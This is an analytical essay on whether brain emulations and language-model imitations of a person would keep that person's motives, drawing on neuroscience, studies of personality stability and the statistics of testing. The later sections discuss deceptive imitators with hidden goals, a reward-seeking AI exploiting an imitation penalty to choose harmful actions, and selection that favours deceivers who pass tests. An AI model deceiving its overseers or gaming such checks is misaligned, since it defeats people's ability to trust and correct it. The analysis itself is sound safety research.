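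To see how much of the mismatch came from chemicals that act outside synapses, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing them. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better than those in normal worms, but still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, one responded to the other in normal worms but not in mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second.

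*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the routes that one class of these chemicals, the neuropeptides, could take. It counts two neurons as linked if one makes a neuropeptide and the other has a matching receptor and lies within reach. Even if neuropeptides travel only within a bundle of nerve fibers, they link 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs linked by neuropeptides also share a synapse. The researchers inferred the map from gene activity and from laboratory tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors, so it shows possible routes rather than measured signals.

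Neuropeptides are important for motives because they help control feeding, sleep, arousal and reproduction across the animal kingdom. Most neurons in the mouse cortex, and perhaps all, make several neuropeptides and have receptors for several.

People who think wiring is nearly enough can reply that a worm is about a millimeter long, so a drifting chemical soon reaches much of its nervous system. Randi and colleagues accept that neuropeptides may be slower, weaker or shorter in range in a large brain. They also note that their altered worms were less active than normal ones, and that some of the mismatch could come from mistaken assumptions in their model. Better models may close part of the gap. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the neurons that command forward and backward movement, and compares the simulated responses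 with Randi and colleagues' measurements. But such models need data on how living neurons behave, and nobody can record a human brain in that much detail. Even for the worm, some recent simulations, including those in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), leave out signals outside synapses.

Modelers could fill in the missing chemistry with typical values for each type of cell, but this may erase differences between individuals. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) reports that related species of worm have the same types of neurons but use different neuropeptides, and differ even more in their receptors. If people also differ in this way, a copy based on averages might have ordinary human motives instead of those of the person chosen to be copied.

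### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

No copy will be exact, so it matters which errors are harmless. People who want to build rough copies early argue that brains tolerate a lot of noise. Artificial neural networks often keep working after engineers remove some of their connections or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to work in much noisier conditions than computer chips do.

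Averaging accounts for much of this tolerance. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of equal size $w$, and the copy gets each one wrong by a random 10%, independently of the others. Most of the errors cancel. As a fraction of the total, the typical error that remains is

$$\frac{0.1\,w \times \sqrt{10{,}000}}{10{,}000\,w} = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If every input is instead 10% too strong, nothing cancels and the total is 10% too high.

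Real errors would probably be partly independent and partly shared. If each of $N$ inputs has a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the relative error in the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho}.$$

With 10,000 inputs and a 10% error in each, a correlation of 0.01 between the errors raises the error in the total from 0.1% to about 1%. Adding more inputs hardly reduces it further, because the shared part of the error does not shrink.

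Shared errors can do even more damage when excitation and inhibition nearly balance. Suppose 5,500 of the inputs excite the neuron and 4,500 inhibit it, for a net input of $1{,}000\,w$. If the copy makes all the inhibitory inputs 10% too weak, the net input rises to $1{,}450\,w$, which is 45% too high. Leaving out a neuromodulator would cause a shared error, since it acts on every neuron that has the right receptor. Independent errors also average out less in small groups of cells, and some functions of the hypothalamus and brainstem depend on fairly few neurons. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, independent errors of 10% leave an error of 1%.

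For example, a tiny amount of the hallucinogen LSD profoundly changes how a person perceives and thinks for several hours. If one microgram of a 100-microgram dose reaches the brain, that is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ molecules, or roughly 10 to 20 for each of the brain's 100 to 200 trillion synapses. The molecules act on the same few kinds of receptor throughout the brain, so their effects do not cancel.

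Supporters of rough copies reply that LSD strongly affects even small groups of neurons in a dish, so a modeler who compared small pieces of the copy with living tissue would notice an error of that size long before running a whole brain. This is a good answer for chemicals that are active during the comparison, but a weaker one for a pathway that operates only in, say, rage or the first weeks of parenthood. The copy could match living tissue in every test and still go wrong when that pathway became active.

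Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, doubts that noise in the brain is harmless, or that a digital computer can imitate it properly. Many quantities in neurons, such as the time between spikes, vary continuously, and Shores argues that this analog imprecision helps people to learn. Shores also suggests, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that this noise is "wild", meaning that extreme events are much more frequent than a bell curve predicts and that each affects later ones. Even a perfect copy might then drift so far from its original that it became a different person.

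Wild noise would also undermine the averaging argument, since the average of errors without a finite variance does not shrink with the square root of their number. But physical limits on how fast a neuron can fire and how strong a synapse can become rule out unlimited errors. Digital computers can also generate noise with frequent extremes and long aftereffects. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser definition of emulation requires precision only down to the level of the brain's own noise, so it already allows copies to diverge within the range of what the original might have done.

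That seems enough to answer Shores about motives. If noise often turned kind people cruel, it would do so in biological brains too, and nobody could rely on the original's character from one year to the next. But rare events matter more when there are many copies. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible, the probability that at least one does is about 63%.

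### Whether a copy must feel its motives

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that a copy of a brain's wiring would want anything. In *Everything and More*, he points out that a connectome, the map of that wiring, leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, although drugs that act on such chemicals can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy without any obvious change to the wiring. The copy might not even have beliefs, because many theories define beliefs partly by how they combine with desires to produce action. Mandelbaum compares it to a giant calculator that nobody would know how to control.

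Mandelbaum argues that copying the chemistry as well, though an obvious response, would remove much of emulation's appeal, which was the hope of copying a mind without finding out how all of its biology works. A more detailed copy also requires more data, and copying a brain molecule by molecule is far out of reach.

This objection is strong against anyone who expects to get a person's motives from a wiring map, but weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose roadmap asks for a database that includes the brain's chemistry. A model could also capture much more than the wiring without copying every molecule. For example, it could track the concentration of dopamine around each cell and the cell's dopamine receptors. That would make emulation more demanding, perhaps much more so, but not impossible in principle.

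Mandelbaum also suggests that wanting something may require feeling something. Two of the three theories of consciousness that Mandelbaum considers would allow an emulation to have feelings. In one, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. In the other, it is conscious when the rest of the mind can use it. Both define consciousness by what mental states do, which software could reproduce. In the third theory, consciousness requires biological tissue, so an emulation on ordinary chips could not be conscious. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out.

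A defender of emulation can leave this question open when arguing about safety. A program that reproduced every effect of dopamine and hormones on a person's choices would choose as the person does, whether or not it felt anything. Philosophers might not call the result a desire, but it would affect everyone else in the same way. Whether the copy felt anything would, however, matter a great deal to whether anyone could wrong it. An incomplete copy may also be more likely to have distorted motives than to have none. The Parkinson's patients who took too much dopamine medicine had very strong desires, some of them for harmful things.

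### Which standard of success safety needs

The table lists Sandberg and Bostrom's standards of success for an emulation and adds what we would learn about motives from each. It omits the preliminary stages of scanning a brain and listing its parts.

| Standard | What the copy has to achieve | What success would tell us about its motives |
|---|---|---|
| Functional brain emulation | Basic brain activity, such as states of sleep and waking | Almost nothing |
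| Species generic emulation | The full range of human behavior and ability to learn | It has human motives, but not necessarily those of any particular person |
| Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills | They probably resemble the original's |
| Social role-fit emulation | Filling a human role, such as a job | They are good enough for the role |
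| Mind emulation | The same kind of conscious experience as the original | It may feel its desires as the original did |
| Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person | Little beyond what the individual standard tells us |

Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unclear how the last three standards relate to one another, or whether an individual emulation would automatically meet them, and their roadmap mainly examines the earlier ones. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, asks the neuroscientist Koene about the social role-fit standard to avoid questions about consciousness. That standard is sensible for asking when emulations might be able to work, but poor for deciding whether to trust them, because an employer may be happy with an accountant who cares much less about other people than the original did. In the most demanding version of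 the standard, people who know the original must be unable to tell the copy's answers from the original's, but they could judge only situations where they already knew how the original would respond.

The individual standard is closer to what is needed for safety, because it also requires the copy's internal responses to be correct. Its weakness is that it compares the copy with other people. The man who killed cats while taking ropinirole presumably still had a brain more like his own earlier brain than like anyone else's, and would have kept most of his memories and skills, so a copy that had changed as much as he did could meet the standard.

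A standard for motives would have to be stricter in some ways and could be looser in others. The copy should give other people's interests the same weight as the original would, including in situations the original never faced. It should also learn from experience in the same way, or its values will drift even if they start out right. But it could forget most of its childhood or lose the ability to play the piano without becoming less safe, and it wouldn't need to count as the same person. In principle, engineers could accept larger errors in some parts of the cortex and concentrate on the hypothalamus, the brainstem, the striatum and the chemicals that act on them. In practice, nobody knows which parts of the cortex store values, so engineers can't tell where larger errors would be acceptable.

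All of these standards assume scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for being able to leave the finest details out of a model without changing the larger behavior. Engineers can predict a laser's output without following each atom, but they cannot do the same for turbulent fluids, where small disturbances keep growing into large ones. In the brain, the finest detail a model needs might be synapses or, at a smaller scale, chemical concentrations, and it may differ from one ability to another. A fly's wiring already predicts much of its feeding and grooming, while the evidence from Parkinson's disease suggests that human motives depend on chemistry that a wiring map does not record.

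Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, to find out which details a model can omit. Such experiments could show what a model needs to reproduce an animal's tendency to eat more when hungry. The experiments could not show what it takes to preserve a person's honesty, and the researchers say their survey does not cover preserving personality.

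## Using machine learning to fill gaps or to imitate a person

Zanichelli and colleagues think that researchers will probably never be able to record single cells throughout a living human brain, for physical and ethical reasons. Anyone who copies a person will therefore have to infer many properties of the neurons. The obvious tool is machine learning, which adjusts the unknown numbers in a model until its output fits some data. But the more of the copy comes from training, the less reason we have to expect it to have the person's motives.

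### What training would have to supply

A scan can supply the state of a particular brain, but an emulation also needs the rules by which neurons respond and change. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, sorts these rules by timescale. For decades, researchers have tested equations for how neurons behave over milliseconds and seconds. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons gain and lose synapses over days and weeks. These slower changes involve more complicated chemistry and are harder to observe, because nobody can image the same intact brain from one day to the next in enough detail to track them.

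To learn the slow rules, a computer would need many examples of how a neuron of known type and state changed after receiving known inputs. The memo suggests growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to measure their chemistry. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

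Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, according to the memo, so researchers might have to learn the rules only once. But small chemical differences matter too. For example, changing a single building block of the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. According to the memo, a copy with slightly wrong rules would probably stay coherent but come to differ from the original, much as a person changes after using a drug for a long time.

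Training can supply anything from a single number to the entire model:

| Kind of model | What comes from the person's brain | What comes from training | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with a few fitted numbers | Wiring | Overall strength of the synapses | Responses of a few neurons |
| Scan with rules learned from tissue | Wiring and chemical labels | How each neuron responds and changes | Measurements from small animals and cells in a dish |
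| Scan trained on results | Wiring | Most of the synapse strengths | An animal's behavior, or success at a task |
| Imitator with brain data | Recordings, used as clues | The whole model | The person's actions |
| Imitator without brain data | Nothing | The whole model | The person's words and choices |

Shiu's fly model belongs in the top row because it has only one fitted number. Two other fly models from 2024, by Lappalainen and colleagues and by Cowley and colleagues, belong in the middle row because their builders tuned them to perform a task or to match behavior.

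Machine learning may also be used after a successful scan. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so its owners would have a strong incentive to train a cheaper neural network to imitate it. Copying the next few seconds of its behavior might be fairly easy, but to copy how its beliefs change over years, the owners might first have to run the expensive emulation through years of experience.

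### A copy that is human for 30 seconds

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the LessWrong forum mainly about emulation research speeding up other AI, also argues that each use of machine learning to fill a gap weakens the case for trusting a copy. That case depends on the copy having the same mechanisms as a human brain. A computer search will usually find some other mechanism that does the job before it finds the one humans have. It is also much easier to train a model to be useful than to train it to be human or good.

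The post imagines a patched-together copy that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds. Its builders did not know how neurons learn, so they trained substitutes to learn about as well. Because of these substitutes, each experience changes the copy a little differently than it would have changed the person, and the copy's mind slowly becomes more alien.

How quickly this happens depends on the kind of error. Suppose that two people differ by an amount $D$ in how much they care about strangers, and that every 30 seconds of experience moves the copy away from its original by $D/10{,}000$. No 30-second test would detect such a small change. After $n$ periods of 30 seconds, the total change is

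$$n\,\frac{D}{10{,}000} \ \text{ if every step goes the same way, or about } \ \sqrt{n}\,\frac{D}{10{,}000} \ \text{ if the steps are random.}$$

In the first case, the copy takes 10,000 periods, or about three and a half days, to become as different from its original as another person would be. In the second, it takes 100 million periods, or 95 years. The numbers are invented, but they show why a brief test cannot establish whether a copy will stay close to its original.

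A commenter on the post suggests that errors resembling random noise might cancel out. The post's author replies that the errors would be systematic, because whole processes would be missing or distorted. The copy might fail to form new concepts or feel no dread when it should. That seems right for learning rules, since the same faulty rule would operate at many synapses. A copy's friends might notice the change and object, as a person's friends do, but the copy would have to learn from their objections using the same faulty rules.

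The commenter suggests restarting the copy every 30 seconds and dividing a large problem among many of these short runs, which pass their work to one another. The post's author doubts that anybody could tell good work from bad in 30 seconds, and guesses that the scheme becomes plausible with runs of around five or ten hours and probably works with runs of a month. But a copy that runs for a month needs roughly correct learning rules, which are the part the builders didn't have.

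### Keeping the training close to biology

This objection is strongest against training a model only to hold a conversation or do a job. For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend the more limited approach of keeping the standard equations for neurons and using machine learning to predict the values in them from a cell's shape and molecules. One such value is how easily current flows through a certain kind of channel. Each value has a physical meaning, so an experiment on similar cells can show that it is wrong.

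Zanichelli and colleagues' best example is a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged them, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The LessWrong post objects that strength is only one electrical property, and that Zanichelli and colleagues give no plausible plan for finding the rules that operate over hours and days.

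Another commenter would start with fruit flies, then emulate mice and small primates, running a battery of tests on each emulation before going further. Davy Deng, a doctoral student whose work the McGovern Institute at MIT describes, considers a small worm the most promising starting point. Emulating animals first could reveal a faulty learning rule long before anyone emulated a person. If an emulated mouse and living mice spent a month learning the same mazes, a faulty rule should cause differences in what they learned.

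These checks are limited because scanning destroys the brain. Researchers could compare an emulated mouse with its littermates, but not with what the same mouse would have become. They would learn whether the emulation changes as mice generally do, but only indirectly whether it changes as that mouse would have. If a person were chosen for emulation because of their unusual honesty, an emulation that learns like a typical human might not be enough to preserve that honesty.

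### Uploading someone by watching them

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes to reach an emulation without a scan. A program would learn to imitate a person from their behavior and brain signals until it worked as they do. The case for trying this rests on four claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely for what the original wanted before the copying.
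- Weak upload necessity: in practice, it is very hard to build an agent that is smarter than a person and aligned with them unless it is built around an emulation of them.
- Strong upload necessity: a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation is impossible.

The post's author is confident in the first claim, thinks the second is roughly true of some people, and finds the fourth plausible. The sufficiency claims are about loyalty to one person, so even if they are true, an emulation of a cruel person might carry out that person's cruel wishes. The author rejects the idea of general "human values" and wants only to align an AI with an individual. The author also expects an emulation made once to drift, so it would have to keep studying its original to stay aligned.

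There is little evidence for the necessity claims. The author has seen no other convincing plan for alignment, and argues that an AI trying to serve someone across a wide range of tasks would need an ever more detailed model of them, which would eventually amount to an emulation. Parents and friends are possible counterexamples, since they care about people they cannot emulate. The author replies that close friends depend on detailed mental models of each other, and that parents partly shape their children's values to match their own. These replies give some support to the claim that near-perfect alignment requires emulation, but an AI that cared about people as much as a good friend does would already be much better than the one Yudkowsky and colleagues feared.

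The plan also has to overcome an objection from Yudkowsky, who compares the imitator to an alien actress. She can predict what a person will do but is not like that person, and may need to be smarter. To see why training might produce such an imitator, suppose a program simulates someone who, in a given situation, takes a certain action once in a million times. One run produces a believable action. But training scores an imitator on the probability it gave to what the person actually did, and estimating that probability by rerunning the simulation would take millions of runs. Training may therefore favor a clever predictor over a simulation, and nobody knows what other goals such a predictor might have.

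If the person's next action were certain, one run of a perfect simulation would be enough to predict it. The post therefore proposes giving the imitator rich recordings from the person's brain, which make the next action much easier to predict. At first the imitator could read off a decision the brain had already made. Trainers would then supply progressively older recordings, so that the imitator had to work out what the brain did between the recording and the action. They would train the imitator from scratch, because a large existing model might start out smarter than the person.

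A problem with this schedule is that older recordings leave more room for chance, and the actress regains her advantage as the action becomes less certain. The imitator must also learn about the person without having to predict the rest of the world. The author calls this the biggest obstacle and thinks overcoming it would require a very carefully constructed training environment.

### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

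Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that imitation is probably safe from the worst outcomes. They reason informally in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that an imitator aims to act as its mentor would, so it should mostly do so.

They then co-wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gives the idea a mathematical form. The imitator considers many models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it. If two leading models put the chance of an action at 70% and 50%, and the chance of the only alternative at 30% and 50%, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time. It asks the person the remaining 20% of the time, and asks less often as it learns. The paper proves a limit on how much more likely any bad event becomes when the imitator acts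 in the person's place, even if mistakes have lasting effects. But the proof assumes that one of the imitator's models is correct, which ordinary neural networks don't guarantee.

Pure imitation also gives no reason to expect abilities beyond those of the person imitated, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. That limit is acceptable in a copy of a trusted researcher, but its owners may want more ability and train it further with rewards. Cohen, Hutter and others examined a version of this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Suppose an AI seeks reward but is penalized for straying from an imitation of someone trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitation reflects uncertainty about what the person would do by giving some probability to very strange behavior. The AI can then choose a harmful action with little penalty, because the imitation gives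 that action some probability too.

### Language models of particular people

Researchers have already built rough imitations of thousands of people by giving language models their interviews or survey answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An updated version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the participants' answers to other questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used answers to more than 500 questions per person to predict how 1,784 people would respond in 19 new studies.

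| Measure | Imitation of the individual | Given only demographic facts | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: same answer on a social survey | 72.8% | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: average error in games for real money (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: closeness to the person's answer (1 is perfect) | 0.748 | 0.746 | – |
| Peng and colleagues: correlation with real answers across people | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |

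The survey result is impressive. Interviews and surveys together closed about 65% of the gap between demographic guesses and people's own consistency. But decision trees, a much simpler statistical method that nobody would mistake for a copy of a person, reached 72.6% using demographic facts and other survey answers. (They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.)

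Like a diary, an interview holds very little information compared with a brain. Park and colleagues' transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or about 65,000 bits at a generous ten bits per word. The 2026 memo estimates that a person's synapses hold about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ bits, about 260 billion times as much. Much of the brain's information may be unrelated to motives, but a language model still has to fill most of the gap with what it has learned about people in general.

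Peng and colleagues found signs of this. In 94% of their measures, the imitations varied less than the people did. On average, the imitations' answers were closer to those the language model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Random answers would score 0.629 for closeness, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests, where a model can have a low average error while staying near the population average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that a set of imitations could match a population's averages perfectly even if someone shuffled which imitation belonged to which person.

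The games are the best evidence about motives, because players chose between keeping money and sharing it or trusting a stranger. Predictions based on detailed knowledge of a person were no better than those based on demographic facts, and the imitations still behaved more like players trying to maximize their earnings than real people did. People's own choices were also inconsistent, which limited how much the predictions could improve.

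On surveys, the bias can run the other way. Peng and colleagues' imitations were more likely than the people they imitated to say that people can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. They were worst at distinguishing between people on some sensitive subjects, including questions where one answer sounds more respectable. An imitation of a ruthless person might therefore sound kind. The bias may come partly from the later stage of training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that this stage makes models from several families behave less like humans.

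Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that an imitation changes as the person does. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates a person's traits and memories from the way experience alters them, and expects this process of change to be the hardest to copy. Brunet would have people who know the original well judge, over a long period, whether the copy has the same range of possible responses. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, which is too short to show whether an imitation would match how the person changes over years.

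## Choosing, testing and resetting the person who is copied

Even if an emulation starts out with exactly the motives of its original, the people choosing whom to copy need to know what those motives are, and behavior is an ambiguous guide. An accountant who has never stolen may be honest, or may simply expect the auditors to notice. To find out, someone would have to watch the accountant secretly when stealing seemed safe, and such occasions are rare in ordinary life. The people choosing would have to rely on candidates' records and psychological tests, at least until they had a copy to experiment on.

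### How well character predicts later conduct

Psychologists measure the stability of personality in two main ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's positions relative to their peers at two different times. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if the earlier positions don't predict the later ones. Mean-level change is how much the group's average score on a trait changes between the two times.

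*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared questionnaires that 1,795 Americans filled in as teenagers and again 50 years later. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Traits moved by half a standard deviation on average, generally toward greater maturity, and 20% to 60% of people changed reliably on any given trait. Adults are steadier over shorter periods. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated that the correlation over 6.7 years was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at age 30, and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Later research suggests that the correlation levels off sooner, at around 25.

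These correlations show what to expect of somebody chosen for an outstanding character. Suppose honesty follows a bell curve and is as stable as the traits in these studies, and a candidate is two standard deviations more honest than average, which puts them above about 98% of people. With a correlation of $r$, their expected later position is $2r$ standard deviations above average. If $r$ is 0.74, that position is above 93% of people, and the candidate has about a 1% chance of ending up less honest than average. If $r$ is 0.31, it is above only 73% of people, and the chance of ending up below average is about 25%.

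Character is less stable than most people would guess. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, analyzed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. They found that average levels of the "Big Five" traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness, change over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem do, and often more. The 887 Americans they polled expected personality to change less than nearly everything else in the comparison. A committee that relied on intuition to choose whom to copy would probably also overestimate how stable that person's character is.

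None of the Big Five personality traits is a motive, though. The trait Honesty-Humility comes closer, since it describes people's willingness to pass up chances to exploit others even when punishment is unlikely. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, a paper about a bribery game, cites a large reanalysis in which people who scored higher on this trait behaved less dishonestly, with a medium-to-large effect.

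Employers have tried for decades to predict who will steal or break rules, often with questionnaires called integrity tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation varied widely with the source of the misconduct reports, from 0.42 for workers' own reports to 0.15 for employers' records and 0.11 for reports by other people. The figure for workers' own reports may be too high, because people who are frank in one questionnaire are likely to be frank in the next, and the other two may be too low, because some misconduct goes unnoticed.

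On average, integrity tests predict conduct only modestly. If a committee took the top 1% of scorers and conduct followed a bell curve, the people it chose would typically behave better than about 80% of the population with a correlation of 0.32 between scores and conduct, or 66% with a correlation of 0.15. The tests also work much better in some settings than in others. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that integrity tests have an average correlation of 0.31 with job performance, down from an older estimate of 0.41. The spread around that average implies a correlation below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

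Candidates can also fake their answers. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues examined how well personality tests predict the outcomes employers care about. In matched studies, the correlation was 0.27 when little depended on the result and 0.12 when a lot did, while in unmatched studies the gap was smaller (0.17 against 0.13). In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found average differences in validity of at least 0.05 for the Big Five traits. Someone who hoped to become the template for a million workers would have a stronger reason to fake than a job applicant does.

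### Speed, isolation and power

All of this evidence comes from biological people living at the usual speed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organization Forethought on how values could become permanent, lists four things that change what people want: hunger and other bodily conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An emulation need not go hungry or age, so part of the change that psychologists measure might stop. Social pressure and new ideas would remain, and we cannot tell from the personality studies how much each cause contributes.

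Speed makes whatever drift remains arrive sooner. At a hundred times human speed, Roberts and DelVecchio's 6.7 years would pass in about 24 days, and the 50 years of the American study in six months. (The teenagers in that study had more growing up to do than an adult candidate would, so 0.31 is probably too pessimistic for a copy of a 45-year-old.)

A fast copy would also be isolated from anyone who thinks more slowly. At 100 times human speed, it would wait almost 17 minutes by its own clock for a friend who took ten seconds to answer a question. It would therefore talk mainly to other fast emulations, and if these were all copies of the same person, it would seldom hear an opinion very different from its own. The closest human comparisons are prisoners in solitary confinement and crews at polar stations, but neither is very close. Prisoners suffer many other hardships, polar crews eventually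 go home, and neither group has lived for decades among copies of themselves. There is no sound basis for a numerical estimate of how this isolation would affect the copy.

Psychologists have studied power much more, but a lot of the older evidence that it corrupts is weak. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a critical review, notes that many experiments gave participants hints about how the researchers expected powerful people to behave. Studies of real leaders have a different problem, since corrupt people may seek power in the first place. Recruiting volunteers to be copied could run into the same problem, because those keenest to have a million copies of themselves in positions of trust may be unsuitable.

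Some experimental effects have also shrunk when the experiments were repeated. In *When those who know do share*, participants held information important to a shared task. In the first of three experiments, those with high power who were told to focus on the task shared an average of 0.80 pieces of this information, compared with 1.71 for those with low power. In the third and largest experiment, the averages were 1.37 and 1.71, and the effect size had fallen from a correlation of 0.24 to 0.09. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful people were, though the effect varied with how visible the behavior was to others.

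A more plausible view is that power strengthens the traits a person already has. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies, which found that power amplifies people's emotions and existing traits. Two experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) fit this view. Participants who had first been led to think favorably about cheating cheated more when they felt powerful, and those led to think badly of it cheated less.

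If that holds for emulations, choosing the right person matters even more than it would for an ordinary job, because power would amplify slight vanity as well as kindness. But the power in these experiments is usually a brief role or a memory of having been in charge. That is far less power than controlling an army, and nobody has measured what happens in between.

### From a saved state to a tested worker

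Testers could examine an emulation far more thoroughly than a questionnaire allows. They could use the saved state that Shulman proposed as a remedy for value drift, because whatever they learn about one copy initially applies to every other copy made from the same file. Random damage to the file is a minor worry because, as *AGI and Lock-in* explains, if engineers keep several backups, the chance that damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with their number.

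Testers then start many copies, giving some psychological tests and putting others in staged situations, such as an apparent chance to steal secrets or a superior who gives a criminal order. *AGI and Lock-in* describes thousands of separate conversations with the same person, some relaxed and some very stressful, with simulated drugs or direct changes to the simulated brain chemistry. A few copies might spend years in different environments so that testers could see how they turned out. Because each copy starts from the same file, none remembers what happened to the others.

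Meanwhile, inspectors watch the software itself. They can record every simulated neuron, but the recordings alone would not explain how the brain works if engineers had copied it without understanding it as a whole. The inspectors could still train a program to recognize particular states. For example, they could ask thousands of copies to lie or tell the truth, and look for patterns of activity that separate the two in that one brain. Those patterns might not appear when a copy lies for its own reasons, since a lie told on request carries no risk.

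Next, the testers choose which saved state of the person to use. If the first one is unsuitable, they can save the person at other moments or try to improve them. Shulman describes a way to raise productivity by putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, keeping the best as the template for the next round, and deleting the rest. The same method could also be used to cultivate motives.

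Repeated selection has a danger of its own, which is that it favors anything that is good at passing. Suppose one candidate state in 1,000 belongs to a skilled deceiver who always passes, and the tests are so strict that only 1% of the others do. The share of deceivers among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

In this example, the strict tests make deceivers about 90 times as common. The numbers are invented, and saved states of one decent person should differ much less than the example assumes. The problem would be worse if the testers chose among many volunteers, or among heavily altered versions of one volunteer.

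Finally, the owners put copies of the chosen state to work for a short time, delete them, and start fresh ones from the same file. Shulman has in mind tasks of perhaps less than an hour. Salamon likens the result to a panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, because carefully testing people and limiting their roles could make their behavior more predictable than has ever been possible. Salamon adds that moral objections might prevent this.

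### How much a clean test record proves

Let $p$ be the probability that a copy betrays its owners in a single run. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

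After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the owners then start a million copies, the trial results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. The last column of the table assumes that each trial lasts an hour and costs $20,000, the lower of the two running costs in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition.

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows among a million copies | Cost of the trials |
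|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | $600,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $60 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $60 billion |
| 58 million | 0.000005% | 0.05 | $1.2 trillion |

The last row shows what it would take to be 95% confident that the chance of even one failure among the million is no more than 5%. The rates are per run, and each replacement copy starts a new run. If owners replaced a million copies every day, 3,000 clean trials would be consistent with as many as 1,000 failures a day.

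The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve with copies of one person because they share every opinion, blind spot and grudge. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and put 100 copies through each. If the copies nearly always react to a scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 30, and the first row of the table applies. Adding copies would hardly help, so the testers would need more scenarios. Ideally, they would draw these at random from the situations in which the copies will later work, but they can't sample situations that haven't happened yet.

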